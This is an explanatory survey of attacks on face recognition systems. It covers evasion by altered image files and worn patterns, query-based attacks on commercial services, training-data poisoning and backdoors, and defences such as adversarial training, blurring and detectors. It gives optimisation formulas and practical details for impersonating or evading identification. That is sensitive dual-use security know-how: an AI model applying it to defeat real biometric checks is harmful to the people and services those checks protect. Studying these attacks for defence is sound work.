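# Attacks on face recognition: evasion at test time and poisoning at training time

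## How a face recognition system works and where it can be attacked

Face recognition compares the face in a new image with stored records of known faces. People use it to unlock phones and approve payments, border posts to check travellers, and licensing offices to stop one person from collecting documents under several names. Modern systems rely on deep neural networks, which learn to tell people apart by training on large collections of labelled photographs. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) reports that such networks have raised accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test made of everyday photographs, from 97% to above 99.8%.

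Those scores were measured on people who were not trying to fool the system. Someone who wants to pass for another person or escape recognition has two broad options. An evasion attack alters the face or the image at the moment of use and leaves the system unchanged. A poisoning attack happens earlier and corrupts either the photographs used to train the system's networks or the reference faces it stores. Which attack is possible, and what it requires, depends on how the system turns a picture into a decision.

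### From photograph to match

Suppose Alice walks up to a camera at an office door. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) describe five stages between her face and the lock in their *SoK*, or "systematisation of knowledge", a type of security paper that organises a field and tests its claims.

The first stage is detection, in which a neural network takes the camera image at 640 by 640 pixels and outputs a box around each face and the positions of five landmarks, such as the eyes. The next stage, alignment, involves no learning. A geometric transformation shifts, rotates and scales the crop so that the eyes are 30% and 70% of the way across and a third of the way down. This removes differences in position and tilt that are unrelated to identity. Alignment improves accuracy modestly. Kilany and Mahfouz cite an increase from 98.87% to 99.63% for FaceNet, an early deep face recognition network,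 after its designers added alignment.

The next stage is the antispoofer, a second network that takes a 224 by 224 crop and scores whether the camera is seeing a live person or a printed photo, a replayed video or a mask. *A Survey of Face Recognition* (2022) notes that industrial systems run this check before the recognition network. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) distinguishes a cascade, in which only faces that pass as live go on to matching, from a parallel design that runs both checks and combines the results. The same paper calls antispoofing the most important part of the pipeline, because fooling the matcher doesn't help an attacker whom the antispoofer has already rejected. This reasoning applies to unlocking a door or a phone, but less so to a service that searches uploaded photographs, where there is no live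 person to check.

A third network, the feature extractor, then converts the aligned 112 by 112 pixel face into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that represents the face. A good extractor produces similar embeddings for two photos of the same person and dissimilar embeddings for photos of different people. The last stage, matching, compares the new embedding (the probe) with one that the system stored when Alice enrolled. Enrolment runs through the same stages but ends by storing her reference embedding in a database called the gallery. If a person supplies several enrolment photos, operators can average the embeddings or keep them all and use the best score.

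The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. For a probe $e_1$ and a reference $e_2$, the system declares a match when

$$\cos(e_1, e_2) = \frac{e_1 \cdot e_2}{\|e_1\|\,\|e_2\|} \geq \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a threshold that the operator sets after training. Most systems scale embeddings to length one, so the denominator drops out and only direction matters. *AuraMask* (2026), a project that designs photo filters against face recognition, puts the same rule in terms of distance: two embeddings closer than a tuned threshold count as the same person.

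### A gallery on a circle

We can simplify the 512-dimensional embeddings to points on a circle, each described by a single angle, and still keep most of what matters. Alice's reference is at 0 degrees and Bob's is at 90. Two embeddings match when they are within 60 degrees of each other, which is a cosine of at least 0.5.

When Alice comes to the door with a new haircut and in slightly different light, her probe lands at 20 degrees. It scores cos 20° = 0.94 against her own reference, which is a clear match, and cos 70° = 0.34 against Bob's, which is too low to match. A probe anywhere between 30 and 60 degrees would match both of them, which suggests a weakness in the system.

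The angles are realistic. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, measured them for their own extractor on LFW. A photo lay on average about 28 degrees from the centre of its own person's photos, and the nearest other person's centre was about 67 degrees away. But the circle makes the space look more crowded than it is. Each reference accepts an arc of 120 degrees, so only three people fit on a circle before the arcs overlap. In 512 dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, and Deng and colleagues calculate that the expected angle between a person and their nearest neighbour shrinks only slowly as the number of people grows from ten thousand to a hundred million.

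Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. The false acceptance rate is the share of different-person pairs that the system wrongly matches, and the false rejection rate is the share of same-person pairs that it wrongly rejects. Raising the toy threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 makes it much harder for Bob to pass as Alice, but the system then also rejects Alice herself, who scored 0.94. Le Roux and colleagues measured this tradeoff on IJB-B, a collection of photos and video frames taken in uncontrolled conditions. With the threshold set to accept one in 1,000 different-person pairs, an extractor called IRSE50 rejected 4.7% of same-person pairs. At one in 10,000, it rejected 8.2%. GhostFaceNetV2, a lightweight network, rejected 16.7% and 30.7% at the same two settings.

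A false acceptance rate of one in 10,000 means that the system wrongly matches about one in 10,000 pairs of different people when nobody is trying to resemble anyone else. It does not limit how often an attacker can succeed by deliberately searching for an input that matches.

### One-to-one and one-to-many

The system at the door might read Alice's badge and then compare her face with the one reference on file for that badge. This one-to-one comparison is called verification. The system might instead search the whole gallery for the reference closest to her face, without using a badge. This is called identification, or one-to-many comparison. *SphereFace* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017) describes identification as verification repeated against every person in the gallery.

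The chance of a false match grows when a system compares a face with everyone in a gallery. With a false acceptance rate of one in 10,000 and a gallery of 10,000 people, a stranger would have about a 63% chance of matching at least one of them if the comparisons were independent, which is only roughly true in practice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known public tests of these algorithms, therefore treats one-to-one comparison and one-to-many search separately. For one-to-many search, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) defines the false positive rate as a function of both the threshold and the number of people enrolled. NIST's one-to-one series ranks algorithms by false non-match rate, in effect the false rejection rate, and was still adding new entrants in March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE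 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

Günther, Cruz and colleagues (2017) argue in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* that a threshold borrowed from verification is a poor way to reject strangers in a search. They enrolled 602 people from LFW, then added probes from 4,096 people who were new to the system. Plain cosine similarity worked well when every probe belonged to someone in the gallery, but badly when the probes included strangers. Their extractor predates the training methods now in common use, so the size of the gap may not carry over, but the problem is general. At an airport, for example, nearly all the people who pass a watch-list camera are not on the list.

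Günther and colleagues call that situation "open-set", but the word has a second meaning that matters more for poisoning. Liu and colleagues call a model closed-set if it classifies faces among the people in its training data. Alice and Bob would each be one of the network's outputs, and adding Carol would mean retraining. An open-set model only produces embeddings, which can be used to compare people who weren't in the training data. The operator adds Carol by storing one more embedding.

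### Training on some people to recognise others

Nearly all current systems are open-set, but their extractors learn by classification. During training, engineers attach an extra layer to the network, with a column of weights $W_j$ for each person $j$ in the training set. For each photo, the loss function penalises the network for giving the correct person a low score relative to everyone else. Each column comes to act roughly as a centre, a direction around which that person's embeddings cluster.

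With an ordinary classification loss, the loss is already low once the right person scores somewhat higher than the rest, so each person's embeddings can spread almost to the border with the next identity. This works for sorting photos of the training identities but less well for strangers, whose embeddings the system compares by angle alone. *SphereFace Revived* (2021) describes this as a mismatch between a closed-set training task and an open-set test. The standard fix is a margin-based loss, which makes the training task harder than it needs to be so that each person's embeddings bunch together and leave gaps between people.

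ArcFace, the loss that Deng and colleagues introduced, does this with one addition. For photo $i$ of person $y_i$, let $\theta_{y_i}$ be the angle between the photo's embedding and its own person's centre, and let $\theta_j$ be the angle to the centre of person $j$. Averaged over $N$ photos, with $n$ people in the training set, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{\substack{1 \le j \le n \\ j \neq y_i}} \exp\big(s\,[\cos\theta_j - \cos(\theta_{y_i}+m)]\big)\Big)$$

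The margin $m$ makes the training task harder by counting each photo in the loss as further from its own centre than it is. The scale $s$ controls how strongly differences in cosine affect the loss. Deng and colleagues set $m$ to 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, and $s$ to 64.

For example, suppose two training identities have centres 90 degrees apart on the circle, and a photo of the first lies 40 degrees from its own centre and 50 from the other. Without the margin, the scores are 64 × 0.77 for the correct person and 64 × 0.64 for the other. The loss is only about 0.0004, so training barely moves the photo. With the margin, the 40 degrees count as nearly 69, so the correct score falls to 64 × 0.36 and the loss rises to almost 18. Training then moves the photo strongly towards its own centre until it is within about 31 degrees.

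Deng and colleagues tested the margin on a training set of roughly 10,000 people. On AgeDB-30, a benchmark with large age gaps between photos, accuracy rose from 88.7% for the version without a margin to 95.2% with it. This comparison slightly overstates the margin's benefit, because ordinary classification without length-one scaling reached 92.3%. Most of the benefit came from tighter clusters, since on LFW the average angle from a photo to its own centre fell from 34 degrees to 28, while the distance to the nearest other person barely changed.

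After training, engineers discard the extra layer, and the training identities with it, and keep only the part that outputs embeddings. One of the training sets that Deng and colleagues used holds 5.8 million images of 85,000 people, and they removed anyone who also appeared in their test sets. Commercial deployments are similar because a vendor trains one extractor and sells it to many customers, none of whom wants to collect thousands of photos of each employee or retrain whenever somebody joins.

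This separation is an obstacle for an attacker. Relabelling some training photos as "Alice" achieves little by itself if Alice is not a training identity and the layer that holds the labels is discarded. To poison an open-set extractor, the attacker has to change where the network places faces in general, including faces that were not in the training data.

### Three points of attack

An attacker can interfere with the pipeline at three points: the probe, the gallery and the training data. These attacks differ in what the attacker must control and how long the damage lasts.

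| Point of attack | What the attacker must control | When it happens | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The face in front of the camera, or the image file that reaches the system | At recognition | One attempt; the attacker must repeat it each time |
| Gallery | An enrolment (their own or a colluding insider's), or a way to change stored references | At enrolment or a later update | Until the operator deletes or replaces the entry |
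| Training data | Some of the images, and sometimes the labels, behind one of the networks | Before deployment, or when the developer retrains | As long as anyone uses the resulting model |

The durations follow from where each change is stored. A software update or a change of lighting may end an attack sooner.

An attack on the probe moves one point on the circle. The attacker may want to match someone else, which is called impersonation, or to avoid matching themselves, which is called obfuscation. If Bob's unaltered probe lands at 90 degrees, he has to shift it by at least 30 degrees to pass as Alice. Alice, whose probe lands at 20 degrees, can evade a one-to-one check by shifting it just over 40 degrees towards Bob. In a one-to-many search, that shift would get her identified as Bob, and to match nobody she would have to shift it more than 80 degrees the other way. The extractor computes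 the angle from the image, so Alice and Bob can change it only by altering what the camera captures or the pixels in a file, for instance with the small calculated changes that researchers call adversarial perturbations.

An attack on the gallery moves a stored reference instead. If Alice's reference moved from 0 to 40 degrees, her own probe would still match it, and so would Bob's unaltered face.

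Poisoning an extractor's training data changes how it maps faces to angles, which affects every gallery that depends on it. The best-studied form of poisoning is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that occurs only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. Detectors and antispoofers also learn from data, so they can be poisoned too. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes poisoned live-face images that teach an antispoofer to let certain spoofs through.

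Some attacks require access to more than one of these points. In the main scenario of Le Roux and colleagues, the attacker poisons the training data of one network, an accomplice inside the organisation enrols while wearing the trigger, and the attacker later shows the same trigger to the camera and is matched to the accomplice. This requires much more than an attack with an altered probe.

### Two words with two meanings

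The word "evasion" often has a narrower meaning in biometrics than in machine learning. Kilany and Mahfouz follow the common machine learning usage, in which it means any attack that alters the input at test time, whatever its goal. Biometrics researchers often use it to mean only obfuscation. In its tests of 82 antispoofing algorithms from 45 developers, NIST set up one scenario for impersonation and another for "evasion", which it defines as trying to avoid looking like oneself. Le Roux and colleagues likewise state that their paper "does not cover evasion attacks", meaning that it deals only with impersonation. But one of the attacks they test is a wearable pattern that works on an untouched model, which would count as evasion under the broader definition.

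The second term is "black-box", which evasion papers use to describe what the attacker knows. Kilany and Mahfouz define a white-box attacker as one with full information about the model, including its weights, and a black-box attacker as one without it, who typically builds the attack on a different model and hopes that it transfers. Le Roux and colleagues use the two terms to describe what the attacker can change. Their black-box attacker can alter only the training data, while their white-box attacker may also alter the loss function or supply the finished model. "Data-only" is a clearer name for their black-box attacker. The difference matters when comparing threats, because a black-box evasion attacker may need no access to the developer, while a data-only poisoner has to get altered images into the training set.

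## Evasion by changing the image file

Many face recognition services accept image files. A bank may ask a new customer to upload a selfie, and a photo search site takes whatever picture a visitor submits. Anyone who controls the file can set every pixel value exactly, without accounting for lighting or camera angle. Attacks with glasses or stickers worn in front of a camera use the same mathematics but give the attacker less control.

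### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let $x$ be the original image, with every pixel value scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $F$ be the feature extractor and $e_A$ Alice's stored reference embedding. Bob wants to pass as Alice, so he looks for a change $r$ to his own photo that solves

$$\max_{r}\ \cos\big(F(x+r),\, e_A\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |r_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every pixel value } i$$

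The attack succeeds if the similarity reaches the threshold $\delta$. The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small enough that a person looking at the photo still sees Bob and notices nothing odd. A common choice for $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps.

If Alice wants to avoid a match in a one-to-one check, she starts from her own photo and minimises the same quantity until it drops below $\delta$. In a one-to-many search, she minimises her highest similarity to anyone in the gallery.

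Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, look for the smallest change to the image that makes the attack succeed. Other papers report the success rate for a fixed size of change, which isn't directly comparable with the size of change needed for success.

### One gradient step, then many

An attacker who has the extractor's weights can compute the gradient of the similarity. It has one entry $g_i$ for each pixel value, which is the rate at which similarity rises as that value rises. To lower her similarity as fast as possible within the limit, Alice reduces every value that has a positive gradient by $\varepsilon$ and raises every value that has a negative one by the same amount:

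$$r_i = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i), \qquad \text{change in similarity} \approx -\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

Bob does the same with the sign reversed.

A 112 by 112 colour image has 37,632 values. Suppose Alice's photo scores 0.80 against her reference, and the average absolute gradient is 0.0005 (a figure chosen for illustration). Changing a single value by 8/255 shifts the similarity by about 0.000016. But Alice picks the sign of each change so that every shift lowers the similarity, and together they lower it by 37,632 × 0.0005 × 8/255, or about 0.59. Her similarity falls from 0.80 to 0.21. On the toy circle, this moves her from 37 degrees away from her reference to 78 degrees, well past the 60-degree limit for a match.

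Random noise of the same size would barely change the similarity. About half of the shifts would raise it and half would lower it, so they would mostly cancel. If the gradients were all of similar size, the typical net change would be around 0.003. An extractor can therefore work well on grainy photos and still fail on a calculated change that is no more visible.

The linear estimate only works for small changes. With a limit of 32/255, it would predict a drop of 2.4, but similarity ranges from −1 to 1 and can fall by at most 2. The gradient also shifts as the image changes, so Alice may need to raise a value halfway through that she should lower at the start, and a single large step overshoots. The estimate also fails if the photo is the same file as the reference, because similarity is then at its maximum and the gradient is zero. A small random change to the photo is enough to give the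 attack a nonzero gradient to follow.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) handles these problems by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(g^{(k)}\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ clips each value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) ran PGD for 40 steps with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ against five closed-set networks. When the attack used the target's own weights, 94% to 100% of obfuscation attempts succeeded.

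### Transfer from a substitute model

Attackers rarely have the weights of a commercial system, so many alter an image to fool a substitute model and then use that image against the commercial system. This transfer often works because networks trained for the same task learn similar features.

*FACESEC* is a framework for measuring how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. Its tests vary the kind of change, the attacker's knowledge and goal, and whether each photo gets its own change or a whole batch shares one. Tong and colleagues also used two techniques that help an attack transfer. One is momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps and makes the attack less likely to depend on a quirk of the substitute. The other is to attack several substitutes at once, since a change that fools all of them is more likely to fool another model.

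For PGD against the closed-set networks, with one test photo for each of 100 people, obfuscation succeeded at these rates:

| Target network | Attacker knows neither | Knows training data | Knows architecture | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 40% | 51% | 93% | 94% |
| FaceNet | 83% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 18 layers | 87% | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 87% | 90% | 81% | 99% |
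| ArcFace, 101 layers | 81% | 78% | 86% | 96% |

Tong and colleagues conclude that knowing the architecture is much more useful than knowing the training data. This is clearly true for VGGFace, but the order is reversed for the 50-layer ArcFace. With 100 photos, a gap of a few points means little. The results in the first column also favor the attacker, because when the architecture was unknown, the substitute was a group of the four other networks, so an attack on one ArcFace model drew on two closely related models.

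Open-set systems are the more realistic target. Tong and colleagues tested them with a threshold set to accept one in 1,000 pairs of different people. PGD without any knowledge of the target succeeded on 26% of photos for VGGFace and 55% for FaceNet. Both rates are lower than for the closed-set versions, even though the paper's main conclusion is that open-set systems are more vulnerable. That conclusion is based mainly on wearable-style changes such as patterned glasses, which transferred much better to the open-set models.

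A change that works on one photo usually fails on others. Against the 101-layer ArcFace, an attacker with full knowledge of the model succeeded 96% of the time with a change made for a single photo, 91% when five photos shared one change, 24% with ten and 3% with twenty. This matters little to someone altering image files, who can compute a new change for every upload.

More recent extractors are also vulnerable to transferred attacks. In *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026) attacked software that replaces faces in footage with synthetic ones so that people can share the footage without revealing who is in it. The software uses an ArcFace extractor to read each person's identity. If an attacker alters the input so that ArcFace misreads the face, the replacement may still resemble the real person.

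The researchers measured how often the supposedly anonymous face still matched the original, using matchers set to accept one in 1,000 pairs of faces from different people. The rate was 0.17% without an attack and 20.1% with changes computed on ArcFace itself. It was 8.9% for changes computed on ElasticFace and 8.5% for CosFace, both of which compare faces by angle, as ArcFace does. For FaceNet, which compares them by straight-line distance, it was only 1.7%. With matchers set to accept one in 100,000 such pairs, the rates for ArcFace and ElasticFace fell to 7.3% and 1.6%.

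These are averages over ten kinds of attack and six matchers, so the best attacks did better. They also measure what survives when a face is replaced, which is a harder test than fooling a matcher directly. The pattern, though not the figures, carries over to ordinary face recognition, where a substitute works best when its training resembles the target's. Attackers can easily meet that condition, because margin-based extractors are the industry standard and freely available.

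### Querying the system

Attackers can also learn from the target system's outputs. Dong and colleagues assumed the least informative output, a plain "match" or "no match". To impersonate Alice, their method starts from a photo of Alice, which already matches, and makes small random changes that tend to make the image more like a photo of Bob. It keeps a change only if the system still reports a match. After enough queries, the image looks like Bob but still matches Alice.

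A blind search through 37,632 values would be very slow. The method therefore searches a coarser 45 by 45 grid and favours directions that have worked before. Every image it produces already fools the system, so a success rate would tell us nothing, and Dong and colleagues report how visible the change is after a given number of queries. Their figures are average squared changes, which convert to these typical changes in brightness steps out of 255, for impersonation against ArcFace on 500 pairs of photos:

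| Queries | Typical change per pixel value |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 steps |
| 5,000 | 3 steps |
| 10,000 | 1.6 steps |
| 100,000 | 0.9 steps |

The method was far more efficient than earlier methods, the best of which still needed changes of about 21 steps after 5,000 queries. Dong and colleagues also tried it on Tencent's commercial face verification service, counting a similarity score above 90 as a match and allowing at most 10,000 queries. The typical change was about 13 steps, compared with about 33 for two older methods. The test covered only ten pairs, on the service as it stood in 2019, but it showed that the approach could work on a system whose design the attacker doesn't know.

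A service should easily detect thousands of near-identical queries about one person. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) reduced the number to 100 per target against Amazon's face comparison service. They prepare all 100 images in advance, so no query depends on the answer to an earlier one and there is no gradual refinement for a defence to detect. Their method needs the service's similarity scores, and it generates a new synthetic face instead of altering an existing photo.

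In the main tests, up to 93.87% of the generated faces matched their target at the service's default threshold of 0.8, and at most 13.70% did at 0.99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement. On CelebA-HQ, a set of high-quality celebrity portraits, the best results at the two thresholds were 99.2% and 41%. The attack depended on the scores, since a version that relied on transfer alone succeeded 0.01% of the time on the group of targets that produced the 93.87% figure.

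The count of 100 leaves out a one-off set-up that can take up to 10,000 scores. Those scores compare the attacker's own images with one another and don't involve the target, so the attacker can reuse them for every later victim. A service could block this attack by returning only a yes or no, although Kim and colleagues suggest that European rules on explaining automated decisions may make this difficult. The service would still be exposed to the slower search that Dong and colleagues used.

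### The IJCB 2025 challenge

Researchers usually test a defence on attacks they choose themselves, which makes defences hard to compare. A competition at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB) gave every team the same data and a hidden test. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition's two tracks. In one, teams built detectors to separate altered photos from clean ones, and in the other they built recognition systems meant to keep working on altered photos.

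The training data contained clean photos and versions altered by ten methods:

| How the methods work | Methods |
|---|---|
| Repeated gradient-sign steps, like PGD | IFGSM (the basic form), MIFGSM (adds momentum), DI2FGSM (randomly resizes and pads the image), TI-FGSM (smooths the gradient), PI-FGSM (concentrates the change in patches) |
| Search for the smallest change that succeeds | LBFGS, Carlini and Wagner, DeepFool |
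| Change only the most influential pixels | JSMA |
| Evolutionary search without gradients | Evolutionary |

The organisers made the altered photos with a publicly available ArcFace model that no team was defending, so the challenge tests whether attacks transfer to other models. The hidden test used visa-style photos and four attacks, of which the teams had seen only PI-FGSM before. The other three were SI-FGSM (another gradient method), a grid of black lines laid over the face, and corruption of the most significant bits of the pixel values.

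The table compares one entry for each type of defence in the recognition track. The first row shows the equal error rate on clean photos, the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. Random guessing would produce an error rate of 50%. The other rows give the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Test | Blurring | Learned image restoration | Adversarial training |
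|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photos, equal error rate | 4.1% | 12.9% | 39.2% |
| Obfuscation, black grid | 71% | 73% | 54% |
| Obfuscation, corrupted bits | 82% | almost 100% | 95% |
| Obfuscation, PI-FGSM | 41% | 28% | 41% |
| Obfuscation, SI-FGSM | 14% | 21% | 41% |
| Impersonation, PI-FGSM | 20% | 14% | 47% |
| Impersonation, SI-FGSM | 6% | 11% | 47% |

The winning entry applied a Gaussian blur to each photo and then passed it through an ordinary FaceNet extractor. Some of its lead came from the extractor, which was the most accurate on clean photos. No team entered the same extractor without the blur, so the results don't show how much the blur contributed.

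All the entries did badly on the grid and the corrupted bits. Both visibly damage the image, so a basic quality check might reject such photos before they reached the extractor. The gradient attacks make calculated changes and are closer to what a careful attacker would submit. They succeeded between 6% and 41% of the time against the two better systems.

Tremoço and colleagues conclude that obfuscation is easier than impersonation. Against the blurring and restoration entries, the two attacks they used for both goals were roughly twice as successful at obfuscation. This makes sense geometrically, because Alice can leave the region around her reference in any direction, while Bob has to reach one particular region. The adversarially trained entry showed the reverse, but it was so inaccurate on clean photos that its results are hard to interpret.

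### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training process. At each step, engineers use a method such as PGD to find a damaging change to each training photo, then adjust the weights $w$ so that the network handles the altered photo correctly:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|r_i|\le\varepsilon} L(w;\, x+r,\, y)\Big]$$

where $L$ is the loss and $y$ the correct identity. The inner maximisation makes training slow, since every update involves several rounds of attack.

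The poor result at IJCB reflects that one entry more than the method, since the model barely recognised people even in clean photos, with an equal error rate of 39%. Rosberg and colleagues used a milder version of the method, fine-tuning a copy of their ArcFace extractor to give an altered photo the same embedding that the original extractor gave the clean one. Matches after an attack fell from 8.5% to 6.0% when the attack was computed on CosFace, and from 20.1% to 12.0% when it was computed on ArcFace itself. The average leak without any attack rose from 0.17% to 0.98%, entirely because of one of the six matchers.

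Rosberg and colleagues call the effect on clean performance negligible, which is fair at lenient thresholds. But on one of their two test sets, with the threshold set to accept one in 100,000 different-person pairs, false rejections rose from 10.9% to 16.7%. An airport or bank would then turn away about half again as many genuine customers, which it would notice.

Larger studies outside face recognition have found larger drops in accuracy from adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a standard collection of images of everyday objects, the adversarially trained models classified 50% to 84% of clean images correctly, against 93.6% for the non-robust reference. Under attack, with changes of up to 4/255, the adversarially trained models classified 26% to 64% correctly.

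*Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) studies a task closer to face identification, because place recognition also works by finding the nearest stored embedding. Standard adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of two models by 9.5 and 6.9 percentage points within three passes through the data. The paper's modified method reached 47.3% and 55.3% accuracy under attack while losing under 5 points of clean accuracy. Standard adversarial training eventually did somewhat better under attack, but lost about three times as much clean accuracy. If the same were true of faces, much of the loss would come from how engineers do the training. However, the result may not carry over, since face systems run at much stricter error rates.

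Adversarial training has the best record against adaptive attackers, who know about the defence and design their attack around it. Tong and colleagues write that adaptive attacks have broken many defences against digital changes, and name adversarial training as one that has withstood them. A likely reason is that the network is trained on attacks made using its own weights. But it is protected only against the kinds and sizes of change used in training, and Kilany and Mahfouz note that adversarially trained models remain vulnerable to other types of attack.

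### Purifying the input

Purification tries to remove the attacker's change from the photo before matching, without modifying the extractor. The simplest version is a blur, which averages neighbouring pixels. Gradient attacks tend to produce noise that varies rapidly from pixel to pixel, so averaging cancels much of it while preserving the broad shapes that identify a face.

Rosberg and colleagues added a Gaussian blur in front of their fine-tuned extractor. With matchers set to accept one in 100,000 different-person pairs, the leak fell almost to zero. Blurring does little harm in this application because only the extractor receives the blurred image, and the output footage stays sharp. It is riskier for a face matcher because it also removes detail that separates similar-looking people. The researchers' accuracy comparison covers the fine-tuned extractors but not the blur, so it doesn't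 show how much blurring affects accuracy.

More elaborate methods use a neural network to reconstruct a clean version of the photo. The restoration entry at IJCB was better than blurring against PI-FGSM, but worse against SI-FGSM and much less accurate on clean photos. A system can also run a detector first and purify only the photos it flags. Kilany and Mahfouz describe this as a way to avoid the high false rejection rates for honest users that come from processing every photo.

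Adaptive attackers are a serious problem for purification. A blur is a simple mathematical operation, so an attacker who knows about it can include it in the gradient calculation and look for a change that still works after blurring. Such a change has to be smoother and may have to be larger, but nothing rules it out. Learned reconstruction is harder to differentiate through, but Kim and colleagues cite a recent face attack designed to weaken purification by diffusion models, which remove noise from an image step by step. Rosberg and colleagues leave adaptive attackers for future work, so their near-zero figure applies to attackers who don't know about the blur.

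### Detecting altered images

A detector rejects files that look altered. It is easy to add to an existing system because it changes neither the extractor nor the photo, but it also rejects some clean photos.

The winning detector at IJCB was a small network that learned to recognise each of the ten training attacks separately and then added up their scores. It missed 0.19% of the attacks in the hidden test and flagged 3.5% of the clean photos. Another version of the same network missed slightly fewer attacks but flagged 17% of clean photos. A third team flagged 0.43% of clean photos but missed 8.7% of attacks. Most of the attacks it missed used the black grid, which didn't resemble anything in the training data.

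These results are much better than those of the recognition track, but a false alarm rate of 3.5% is high for most uses. If one in 10,000 uploads were an attack, the winning detector would stop about 350 honest users for each attack it caught. An operator could send those users to a second check, such as a live video call, but this would be expensive for a large service.

A detector is also a network, so an attacker can try to fool it too. An attacker who has a copy of the detector, or a good substitute, can add its score to the objective and search for a change that makes the photo match Alice and also makes the detector classify it as unaltered. The IJCB organisers made all their altered photos without using the submitted detectors, so the low miss rates apply to attackers who ignore the detector.

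## Evasion by changing what the camera sees

At an office door or a border gate, the system takes its own picture, so the attacker usually can't edit an image file and controls only what is in front of the lens, such as glasses, face paint or the light. The attacker can still use gradients to raise or lower similarity, as with a file, but the result has to keep working after it is printed and photographed.

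### What a physical pattern has to survive

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes how an adversarial pattern loses information when it is printed and again when a camera photographs it. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and paper and cloth hold ink differently. The camera then captures the object at its own resolution, and the attacker may not control the distance, angle or lighting.

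Printing alone defeats the nearly invisible changes that work in files. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) first tested an attack that could alter any pixel of the face in an image file. It always succeeded, with an average change of 1.7 brightness steps out of 255. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 steps, more than 13 times as large as the change.

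Physical attacks therefore make large, visible changes to a small area. Let $M$ be a mask that is 1 where a worn object covers the image and 0 elsewhere, and let $p$ be the pattern printed on the object. The system receives roughly

$$x' = (1-M)\cdot x + M\cdot p$$

There is no limit $\varepsilon$ on how far $p$ may differ from the skin underneath. The eyeglass frames that Sharif and colleagues used covered about 6.5% of the image, and within that area the attacker could use any printable colour.

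The picture then has to get through the pipeline stages before the feature extractor. An impersonator needs the detector to find a face, and small alignment errors will shift the pattern. The antispoofer may reject the picture, and a guard may notice something odd.

Someone who only wants to avoid identification could try to defeat the face detector instead. Sharif and colleagues did this in image files against Viola-Jones, an older detector. They succeeded on 19 of 20 photos by changing pixels, and on all 20 after adding accessories such as a wig and a winter hat. They did not try it with real accessories.

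### Optimising over many views

The standard way to prepare for these variations is called expectation over transformations. Instead of finding a pattern that works on one image, the attacker looks for one that works on average over many simulated views. If Alice wants to avoid a match with her reference $e_A$, she solves

$$\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\cos\big(F(t(x,p)),\,e_A\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(p) + \kappa\,\mathrm{NPS}(p)$$

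Each transformation $t$ places the pattern on her photo and then varies properties such as position, rotation, size and brightness. $T$ is the range of variation she expects. She can't compute the average exactly, so at each step she averages the gradients from a batch of random views. To match Alice, Bob reverses the sign of the first term.

For example, suppose the toy threshold is 0.5 and there are three views of Alice: facing the camera, turned left and turned right. One pattern gives similarities of 0.05, 0.65 and 0.65, and another gives 0.40 in every view. Optimising on the frontal view alone would select the first pattern, which fails when Alice turns her head. Expectation over transformations would select the second, which has the lower average similarity (0.40 against 0.45) and works in all three views. However, a pattern that scored 0, 0 and 0.60 would have a still lower average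 and would fail in one view, so minimising the average doesn't guarantee evasion in every view.

The second term, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{a_{i,j}^2+b_{i,j}^2}$$

Here $a_{i,j}$ is the difference in value between the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ and the pixel below it, and $b_{i,j}$ is the difference between the same pixel and its neighbour on the right. Cameras don't accurately capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels, so they reproduce a smooth pattern better than a speckled one. A smooth pattern also looks more like an ordinary design.

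The last term is the non-printability score. If $C$ is a set of colours that the printer can produce,

$$\mathrm{NPS}(p)=\sum_{i,j}\ \prod_{c\in C}|p_{i,j}-c|$$

The product is zero when a pixel exactly matches a printable colour, and small when it nearly matches one. Sharif and colleagues built their set of printable colours by printing a palette and photographing it, then reduced the more than 10,000 resulting colours to 30 to keep the calculation manageable.

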